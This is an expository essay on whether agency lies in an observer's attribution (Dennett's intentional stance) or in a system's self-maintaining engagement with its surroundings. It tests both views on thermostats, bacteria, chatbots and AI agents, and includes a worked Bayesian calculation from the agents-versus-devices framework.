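# Agency as an observer's attribution and agency as a system's own engagement with its surroundings

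## Two places to look for agency

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what qualifies as an agent. In the broadest sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* records, almost everything is an agent, because any two things in a causal relationship act on each other. The dispute concerns a narrower sense, in which a system acts rather than merely undergoing what happens to it, as a person does when walking down stairs but not when falling down them. One tradition holds that a system is an agent if an observer can predict or explain its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Another holds that agency depends on the system's own organisation, on how it keeps itself going and regulates its dealings with its surroundings, regardless of whether anyone observes it.

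### Four cases

One can ask what would have to be the case for "it acts" to be true of a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a chatbot, or an AI agent working for hours on a task.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the boiler on or off. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a commentary on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes this in mental terms: the device closed a switch at midday because it noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65. The description fits but seems unnecessary, since one simple mechanism explains that event and every other like it. By contrast, the commentary says, an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. So perhaps the animal acts and the thermostat doesn't because describing the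 animal as wanting food unifies behaviour that has no single physiological explanation.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* describes how the flagella form a bundle when they all turn counterclockwise, pushing the cell forward in a "run". If any of them turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell "tumbles" into a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends. According to *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil*, it compares them over time instead, and tumbles less when the concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, is rising. Runs towards the attractant therefore last longer, and the cell's random walk drifts that way. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* says that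 biologists can model this behaviour "down to minute quantitative details", so more biochemistry would not settle whether the bacterium acts. What might settle it is that swimming helps feed the bacterium, which falls apart without food, whereas a thermostat stays intact even if the room gets cold.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it) that engineers have trained to continue text. In training, the network assigns probabilities to the next fragment of a passage, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. To produce a reply, a program feeds the conversation so far into the network, picks a probable next fragment, appends it, and repeats. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out different outputs, each output receives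 a score called the reward, and a procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more frequent. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Suppose the chatbot now produces the sentence "I'll look into that for you." Perhaps a state inside the network plays the part that an intention plays in a person. Perhaps the chatbot counts as having an intention if users can predict its next few replies by assuming one. Or perhaps it has no intention in either sense and has only produced the kind of sentence that people write at such moments.

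An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory. The model generates a command, a surrounding program executes it, the result goes into the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Given a fault in a large piece of software, such a system can work for hours without anyone stepping in, searching the files, trying a repair, running the tests, then discarding the repair and trying another. Calling it an agent does not establish that it has agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) point out in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that an "agent" in computer science need only perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through actuators. Philosophers usually also require that some things be *up to* the system. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a Mars rover, which does impressive things by itself even though whether or how it explores is not up to it.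 The software case is less clear because no one chose the particular sequence of repairs, although the user chose the goal and the developers chose the rewards.

### Action as behaviour with mental causes

The usual account in the philosophy of action started from human beings. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 both explained action through intentional action, which they linked to acting for a reason. Davidson's work then supplied a causal theory, on which behaviour is an intentional action if and only if it is caused in the right way by desires, beliefs and intentions that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. For example, you want to see, you believe the switch works the light, and this desire and belief together cause your hand to move. If the light also alerts a burglar, you alerted the burglar too, but not intentionally, because on Anscombe's and Davidson's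 view one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. On the causal theory, an agent is a being whose internal organisation lets such mental states cause such movements.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" to rule out cases where the right mental state causes the right movement but the person does not act. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip, to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens without his doing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such deviant causes are the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. An engineer who found something like an intention inside a language model would likewise have to show that it guided the output and did not merely trigger it.

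It is doubtful that the bacterium has beliefs at all. A belief has mental content, meaning that it is about something, for example that food is to the left. Under the theory, an agent also combines such contents in reasoning, so that a goal and a view of how to reach it lead to a decision. A chain of proteins links the bacterium's receptors to its motors, and it is hard to find anything in that chain that could serve as a premise. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which excludes bacteria, cats and infants. Others attribute representations to an animal wherever this best explains its behaviour, but that rule also gives unstable results, because simpler drives can sometimes explain the behaviour as well as desires do.

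Chatbots present the opposite difficulty, because they produce plenty of language but it is unclear whether anything inside them corresponds to the words. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) concluded that no AI system was an agent in Davidson's sense, arguing that whatever its states represent comes from human developers and does not emerge from the system itself. He was writing about much simpler systems than today's, but his argument depends on where the states come from, not on how capable the system is. The argument seems too quick, because people also get their words and many of their aims from other people, so an outside origin cannot rule out agency on its own. Longin would need to explain what a person does with borrowed meanings that a trained network does not.

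A defender of the causal theory can narrow it to an account of one important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and allow for more basic kinds beneath it. This protects the theory but leaves the bacterium's status unresolved, because it doesn't explain what the more basic kinds consist in.

### Two ways out

The attribution view keeps the beliefs and desires but no longer requires finding them as separate items inside the system. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with a chess-playing computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. An opponent does best to ask which move would be most rational given the machine's goals and information. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and anything people can predict with it an intentional system. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) made the bolder claim that a system is a believer in the fullest sense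 if the stance can be used to predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity. All four cases then face the same test, which the thermostat barely passes. Dennett considered it about the most degenerate example worth a moment's attention.

The engagement view does not start from beliefs and desires. It draws partly on biology, where Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the early 1970s described a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces itself, including the membrane around it. It also draws on robotics, where Rodney Brooks and Randall Beer in the 1990s traced intelligent behaviour to the two-way influence, or coupling, between a body and its surroundings rather than to abstract symbolic reasoning. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, combined these ideas. It defines an agent as a system that maintains its own boundary, regulates its coupling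 with its surroundings, and does so according to norms that arise from its own need to keep going. A bacterium that swims towards what it metabolises meets this definition without having beliefs, while a thermostat does not meet it, because someone else chooses its setting and nothing it does keeps it in existence.

Readers disagree about whether machines meet this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires metabolism, so artificial systems lack even minimal agency. Longin concluded that every AI system meets it, because each is distinguishable from its environment, uses computing resources to change that environment, and has a goal such as maximising reward. Both readings overlook part of the original. Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow for other self-sustaining organisations, such as patterns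 of neural activity or habits. They also do not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as by optimising an externally fixed function. Reinforcement learning looks very much like this kind of optimisation, at least during training.

### Truth, evidence and consequences

People who ask whether something is an agent may want to know what would make the claim true, what would count as evidence for it, or what follows if it is true. People arguing about AI easily shift from one of these questions to another.

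Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single cells are agents, because a cell's response to light, for example, seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind and not on what that individual has learned. Barandiaran and colleagues count the swimming bacterium as a clear case of an agent. The two sides could both be right about the cell biology and still disagree about which facts make something an agent, so another experiment on flagella would not resolve their disagreement.

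Attribution theorists and engagement theorists can use the same observation as evidence in different ways. Suppose that treating an AI agent as wanting to finish its task yields good predictions. An attribution theorist takes this success to be what agency consists in, while an engagement theorist takes it as at most a symptom and will want to examine the system's mechanisms. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that judgements based on behaviour alone are less well supported than those based on a study of the mechanisms. Neither theorist should put much trust in the mere urge to attribute agency, because people readily see desires and intentions in the movements of animated objects, as psychologists have known since a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Dennett's test is whether such attributions predict behaviour, which is a stricter standard than whether they come naturally.

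Treating something as an agent can have small or large consequences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that the owner of a cat that likes pushing things off surfaces stops leaving mugs on the table. They also argue that if language models were agents like us, we could trust them with responsibilities, whereas we merely rely on machines. Longin holds that an artificial system that counted as an agent could be a moral agent and bear responsibility for its actions. But the step from "agent" to "responsible agent" needs its own argument. Dennett applied his stance to chess computers regardless of whether they were conscious or belonged to the community of moral agents, and nobody holds a bacterium responsible for what it does. A critic may also deny that an AI agent has agency because granting it would excuse the company that runs the system. That worry is about who should answer for harm, and the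 company might have to answer for it whether or not the system has agency.

### Observers and real patterns

Dennett argued in 1981 that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". He was trying to discourage a reading that his earlier wording invites, in which the attribution view is subjective and the engagement view is objective. In 1971 he had written that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on who is trying to predict it and what strategy that person uses.

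*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a criterion for those facts. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than an item-by-item record, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. For example, suppose a picture of 900 black and white dots shows five bars, with a few dots out of place. "Ten rows, ten black then ten white, and so on," plus a list of the stray dots, is shorter than a list of all 900, so the bars are really there. By the same reasoning, if describing *E. coli* as seeking sugar captures its swimming more efficiently than a record of every run and tumble, that pattern existed before anyone had a microscope to observe it.

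Both views appeal to facts. Dennett considers how well a description in terms of beliefs and goals captures what a system does, while Barandiaran and colleagues consider how the system is organised and what its activity does for its own continuation. Looking inside the system is not enough to free the engagement view from the observer's judgement. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses whether to count a given change as the system regulating its coupling with its surroundings or as just another part of that coupling.

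## How the intentional stance attributes agency

To take the intentional stance towards something, an observer first assumes that it is rational. The observer then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. The mouse presumably believes that the cat and the cheese are there, and it wants to eat and to avoid danger, so an observer can predict, without studying its brain or training, that it will go for the cheese.

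### What a system ought to believe and want

Dennett's *True Believers* gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. An observer should assume that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Someone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but usually has no interest in it and so never forms a belief about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes a snake is on a barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these. Language allows much more specific desires.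 For example, it is hard to see how anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette to a creature that couldn't ask for one.

An observer's attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. The mouse's run to the right shows that it believes cheese is there only if it wants cheese, and shows that it wants cheese only if it believes cheese is there. An observer free to adjust both could seemingly make anything look rational. Dennett raises this problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. An observer could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, which would make staying put rational. Dennett answers that the observer already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the stance added no predictive power. With the mouse, the observer settles the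 desires beforehand, from what mice need to survive, and learns something new about where the mouse will go.

### Three stances on one chess program

Suppose you are playing against a chess program and want to know its next move. You could take what Dennett calls the physical stance, and use the laws of physics to trace the currents through the machine until a move appears. This would work in principle, but no one could keep track of so many variables. In practice the physical stance is useful for predicting breakdowns, as when you predict that the computer won't move because nobody has plugged it in. You could instead take the design stance, which means reading the program and working through its instructions. You wouldn't need to know what the chips are made of, but you would be wrong if one failed. From the intentional stance, you would just look for the best move. This is much quicker,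 but you would be wrong if a chip failed or a flaw in the program made it give away its queen.

The intentional stance is the quickest way to predict a chess computer's move, but also the riskiest, and it rarely picks out a single move. Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates about ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave four out of forty. It works less well when the observer plays worse than the machine, because the observer then can't tell which move is best. A beginner facing a modern chess program can't predict its next move but can be nearly certain that it will win. Predictions about people are often like this too. An observer can't use the stance to predict a politician's exact words, but may well be able to predict which side the politician will take.

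The same person can without contradiction use all three stances on the same machine, as its opponent, its programmer and its repairer. So a successful explanation of the program's design does not show that the intentional description was false. It also does not matter to Dennett whether the opponent speaks of the program's beliefs or only of its stored information, since the predictions are the same.

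### The thermostat as the limiting case

For the sake of argument, Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Then he takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to different parts to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states therefore have almost no mental content beyond "this thing is too F", where only the connections determine what F stands for.

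Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to give the device another job without rebuilding it. Once no one can think of another job it could do, Dennett says it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. No single addition turns it into a believer, so a thermostat and a person differ in degree, although the difference is very large.

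This example partly answers the complaint that the attribution view ignores what goes on inside a system. Only a complicated mechanism could behave like something that wants a warm room across so many situations, so success over a wide range of behaviour is evidence of rich internal organisation, though it doesn't show what kind. Dennett thought brains might well contain sentence-like representations corresponding to beliefs, but he treated this as a separate hypothesis that could turn out false. He thought a brain could conform to rules of good reasoning without containing a statement of them, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

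### Martians who need only physics

An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance to predict what a thermostat will do. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that vastly more intelligent beings, say from Mars, might not need it to predict what we will do, because they could predict every human movement from physics. If so, we seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who aren't intelligent enough to predict us without the stance.

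Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. If the Martians can predict only the actual movements, they don't know which differences would have mattered. If they also calculated the result of each alternative and noticed that a huge number of them come out alike, they would have found the pattern that we describe by saying that the broker wants to buy the shares.

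Dennett also imagines a prediction contest. A human and a Martian hear a woman on the telephone say that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating everything that happens on the way, including a near collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. The human can ignore these details because people who want to get home with a bottle of wine usually adjust to whatever gets in their way.

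### What the observer still decides

Human physics is too complicated for any real observer to predict behaviour from, so Dennett's *Real Patterns* turns to a world with simple physics, John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours is on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is off. This rule is enough to predict the whole future of any grid exactly. Some small groups of cells travel across the grid as if they were objects, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such groups. Dennett supposes that someone has built one and that it is playing chess. An observer who knows this can predict what comes next by thinking about the best move, while an observer who knows only the rule has to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred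 thousand ticks to make the same prediction. The intentional description can therefore be useful even to observers who fully understand the physics.

Dennett uses betting to illustrate his claim that the stance's success is an objective matter. Someone who has found a real pattern can get rich by betting on what comes next. Astrologers have got rich by selling their patterns to other people, but never by betting on them.

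Apart from the choice of stance, observers' senses and training limit which patterns they can find. Chess experts, for example, recall positions from real games very accurately but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Observers also have to decide how many errors to accept for the sake of simplicity. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and is often wrong, and Brown, who uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong less often. Jones can place more bets in the time Brown spends calculating, so both may do well, and neither has to be mistaken about which pattern is there.

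Suppose that Brown and Jones have different interpretations of a woman, Ella, which predict her behaviour equally well in the long run but disagree in some cases. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. If she does, Dennett argues, Jones may count this as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. There need be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. This is hard to accept, since it seems that Ella either intended to die or didn't. Dennett thinks the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations is negligible in practice for human beings, because their behaviour is complex enough to rule out most alternatives. Simpler systems provide less evidence, so there may be no single answer to what such a system wants, even if there is a fact about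 how well each interpretation predicts its behaviour.

### Stored answers, remote control and thirsty lawns

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that converses well by looking up stored answers. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many words in an hour. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It handles each later remark the same way, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns.

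Block aimed his argument at a behavioural definition of intelligence, but it is also a problem for the attribution view. Users could predict the replies of his lookup-table machine by treating it as a person with beliefs and desires, so on Dennett's definition it seems to be a true believer. One response is that nobody could build it. Even if the user had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of thirty turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model can't be such a table because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, although it may store some passages word for word.

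This response supports the stance as a practical test, because any real machine that converses this well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It doesn't save the claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, because a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim. A defender could accept that the lookup machine has beliefs, which few people will find credible. Or the defender could require that the right sort of process produce the behaviour, but then the process becomes part of the definition and predictable behaviour is no longer enough.

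Christopher Peacocke raised a related problem in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a body that looks and behaves like a human being but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars, which uses a stored list of what a typical person would do in each situation. We could predict the body's behavior well by attributing beliefs to it, but it seems wrong to say that it has them. An attribution theorist can reply that the observer has picked out the wrong system, and that if anything here has beliefs, it is the whole system of body, computer and radio link. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which emits sensible replies but has no capacity to produce them itself.

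That seems right, and most people would say the same of a phone that displays a chatbot's answers while the computing happens in a data centre. But the reply relies on knowing what causes the movements. Someone who could see only the body could predict the movements just as well by treating the body alone as the agent, so predictive success doesn't show where an agent begins and ends. Including the Martian computer also brings back Block's problem, because the computer works from a stored list.

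John Searle rejected this approach. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, he argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this (Searle, 1980). In later work he distinguished real intentionality, the property of being about something, from as-if intentionality. Someone who says that a lawn is thirsty after a dry week is only speaking as if the lawn wanted water, whereas a thirsty person really wants water, whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

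Dennett thinks that any attempt to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. He can also dismiss the lawn, since calling it thirsty predicts little that we couldn't already predict from the lack of rain. The chess program is a better case for him because the attribution yields new predictions. Searle could answer that a useful description may still be false. They disagree about whether anything beyond the pattern in a system's behaviour makes its beliefs real. People don't normally discover that they are thirsty by interpreting their own behaviour, which suggests that something more is involved. But this may show only that thirst involves a feeling, and it is not obvious that acting does. Searle's distinction rules out the chess program as an agent only if agency requires real intentionality,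 and engagement theorists deny that it does.

### How people attribute agency

In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while nearly all the others told a story about living beings, usually people. The students were wrong if they thought the triangles were agents, but they had not invented the pattern. It came from the agency of Heider and Simmel, who had moved the shapes that way on purpose.

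Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each consisting of three photographs of a humanoid robot, iCub. Each scenario came with two explanations, one referring to a mechanical cause, such as calibration, and the other to a mental state, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider between them, from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic). The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanistic side, but the averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Among the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, answers tended towards the two ends of the scale. Of these, 62 had an average below 50 and 27 had an average above 50.

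Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a robot. The evidence supports this modest claim, but part of it is weak, because they tested whether the average score differed from 0 and a few mentalistic answers would raise it above that. Participants also had to choose between sentences that the researchers had written, and might not have used either explanation unprompted. The study had no human comparison, because explanations like "calibration of motors" sound absurd when applied to a person. Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that asked people to explain human and robot behaviour, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning one. People explained both in similar ways, but were less confident about the robots. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, later developed a revised task to measure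 how much individuals differ in their readiness to adopt the stance.

Even a very simple chatbot can prompt such attributions. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. As Block describes it, any sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some conscious experience, and people who used it more were more inclined to think so. The survey was mainly about experience, though, and someone could think a chatbot pursues goals without thinking it feels anything.

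These studies show that people readily attribute minds, and that the attribution depends on the scene and on who is judging. They can't settle whether iCub or a chatbot is an agent. If being an agent only meant that people attribute agency to you, iCub would be an agent for some participants and not for others. Dennett's test is predictive success, which none of these studies measured. Participants explained what they had already seen or reported what they thought of a system, and nobody scored their predictions of what it would do next. A more relevant experiment would have some people predict a robot's behaviour from its supposed goals and others from a description of its mechanism, then compare their accuracy. Researchers have also proposed formulas that take the human judge out of the comparison, and have tested language models for goals. Even if predictions based on goals were clearly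 more accurate, that would settle whether a system is an agent only for an attribution theorist.

### Testing an attribution by intervening

An observer can also test an attribution by trying to change what the system does. In Dennett's example, a restaurant has a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would understand it, while changing its colour would make less difference. The belief that the sign produces is therefore the right thing to look at when predicting or changing the size of the crowd.

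In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin proposes ranking systems by which ways of influencing them work, which he calls their persuadability. To change how a mechanical clock behaves, someone has to alter its parts. They can change a thermostat's behaviour by adjusting its setting, without knowing how the rest of it works. People can train a dog with rewards, and can change another person's behaviour by offering a good reason. By Levin's central test, the right level of agency to attribute to a system is the one that lets an observer predict and control it most effectively.

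Levin applies this to living tissue. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In experiments in Levin's laboratory, researchers cut worms into pieces and briefly blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again, with no further treatment, the pieces regrew as two-headed worms, although nobody had changed their genes. Levin interprets this to mean that the treatment changed a stored target for the body's shape, much as someone might change the setting of a thermostat, and that the cells then built towards the new target. A sceptic could say that the treatment merely moved the tissue from one stable electrical state to another. But Levin can reply that the idea of a target is useful because researchers can use it to look for a single change that redirects the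 whole process, without controlling each cell.

Intervening on a system can show that an attribution that seemed right at first is wrong. Someone who took ELIZA for an attentive listener could try to change its mind, and would soon find that only the key words affected its replies. This test doesn't help with Block's machine, whose list already contains sensible responses to every argument a user might offer. The test also depends partly on the observer's tools. Before biologists could block the channels between a flatworm's cells, they couldn't change its target this way, though the worms were no different. Levin can reply that the worms would have responded in the same way before anyone had the means to try, which is the kind of answer Dennett gives to the point about undiscovered patterns.

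## How an observer's attribution can be calculated

To calculate whether "it has a goal" is the better description of a system, an observer needs a rival description to compare it with. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call the rival a device, which follows a rule that leads directly from its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent pursues a goal, with occasional errors. Orseau and colleagues think an observer can describe any physical system either way, and they calculate how probable each description is for an observer with particular prior assumptions.

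Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain the parabola without mentioning a goal. For a thermostat, the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature", which would explain why a thermostat is a borderline case of agency. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A full account of how the network reacts consists mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So even a purely reactive system can be easier to describe as an agent.

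### From a path to a probability

The observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions. Let A be the probability that the agent description gave to the actions the system then took, and D the probability that the device description gave to them. Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

In the experiments, the system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid. The grid contains four coloured balloons, and each is a possible goal with a prior weight of 1/4. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a path of n steps and a goal u, averaging over these values gives

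A(u) = 1/(b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ) × 1/(n + 1) × 1/C(n, k)

Here k is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of n. On those k steps, b is the number of equally good best actions. On the other steps, b is the number of actions that were not best. A is the average of A(u) over the four goals.

A device on this grid reacts only to its own last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. Each combination of the two is a context. The observer has no idea beforehand what the device does in each context, and learns from what it has done there so far. For each context the formula is

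D(context) = 3! × c₁! × c₂! × c₃! × c₄! / (c + 3)!

where c₁ to c₄ count the moves up, down, left and right in that context, c is their total, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. D is the product over all the contexts that occurred.

Orseau and colleagues calculated both probabilities for a range of paths. They report each probability as a score, the negative of its natural logarithm, so a lower score means a better prediction. Each point of difference between two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

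| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
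| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The 66-step journey was clumsy, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. A short rule predicts the path of the triangle that turned at walls much better than any of the four goals does, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid the walls.

Two of these results depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allowed. For the triangle that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used an agent description in which goals can switch. With a fixed goal, the agent score would have been 92.14, and the device description would have scored better. For the random triangle, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that it is a device. But an observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The formula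 does not include "neither" as an option, so 0.92 means only that the device description fit the moves less badly than the agent description did.

### Ten steps to a balloon

Suppose the triangle moves five steps up and then five steps right on an open grid and reaches a balloon. The other three balloons are equally far from its starting point in the other diagonal directions.

During the first five steps, up and right were equally good ways to approach the balloon, so b is 2 each time. After that only right was best, so b is 1. All ten steps were best actions, which makes C(10, 10) equal to 1. With the prior weight of 1/4 for this balloon,

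A = 1/4 × 1/2⁵ × 1/11 = 1/1408 ≈ 0.00071

The other balloons add a few per cent to A, too little to change the rounded results below.

For the device, assume that its last move before the path began was up and that the balloon's cell looks empty to it. With an empty cell ahead and "up" as its last move, it went up five times and right once, which gives 3! × 5! × 1!/9! = 1/504. With an empty cell ahead and "right" as its last move, it went right four times, which gives 3! × 4!/7! = 1/35. So

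D = 1/504 × 1/35 = 1/17,640 ≈ 0.000057

P(agent | actions) = 0.00071 / (0.00071 + 0.000057) ≈ 0.93

After six steps the device description is still slightly more probable, because going straight on is easy to learn. But nothing in front of the triangle had changed before the turn, so the device description gave the turn a probability of only 1/9, while an agent heading for this balloon would have turned with probability 6/7. The agent description therefore becomes more probable at the seventh step. If the device could see the balloon just before reaching it, the last move would occur in a new context, D would drop to 1/40,320, and the probability of "agent" would rise to 0.97.

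Now suppose the observer had also considered a device that follows exactly this path whatever is on the grid, and had given it 1/100 of the prior weight among devices. It predicts all ten moves with certainty, so

D = 1/100 × 1 + 99/100 × 1/17,640 ≈ 0.01006

P(agent | actions) = 0.00071 / (0.00071 + 0.01006) ≈ 0.07

The triangle did the same thing in both calculations. Even a weight of about 1/1,500 for the exact-path device would lower the probability to a half.

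Whether 1/100 is reasonable depends on what the observer knew beforehand. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-step paths. An observer who spread the 1/100 evenly over them would give this path about a hundred-millionth, and the probability of "agent" would stay at 0.93. Giving this path the whole 1/100 only because the triangle took it would repeat the mistake of attributing to Dennett's lectern a desire to stay where it is. But an observer who knows that a toymaker sells triangles programmed to go five up and five right has a good reason to give it 1/100. Such an observer could also test for a fixed path by moving the balloon and running the triangle again, since the exact-path device would return to the old spot.

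Orseau and colleagues also describe a more principled way to set the weights. The observer includes every rule that a computer could follow, and gives each a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits in some chosen programming language. The initial weights matter less as the path gets longer. However, one of these rules is "work out the best action for this goal and take it", so an observer can always rewrite an agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits to the description. More evidence can therefore favour the agent description only up to a limit. Penalising devices for computing time as well as length weakens this limit, but it risks making everything look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising long goals more heavily. That seems sensible, but the observer still has to decide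 how large the penalty should be.

### A goal for every system

The triangle had only four possible goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) removed this kind of limit and found that all systems behave as if they were pursuing some goal or other.

The observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, not just what it did once. The observer then imagines a task, which consists of an environment and a signal that marks success. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of ever producing the signal, the observer may describe the system as believing that it is in this environment and trying to succeed there. The imagined environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

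One such environment, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom", suits every system because success never comes, whatever the system does. All behaviours are then equally good, so the attribution is useless for prediction. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only best one, so that anyone who knew the task could predict what the system would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by McGregor, timorl and Virgo, proves that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history of inputs.

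Random systems fail because they can't be the only best system at a task. For example, if a system goes left or right on the toss of a coin, its chance of success at any task is the average of the chances of a system that always goes left and one that always goes right. At least one of those two does as well as the coin-tosser or better.

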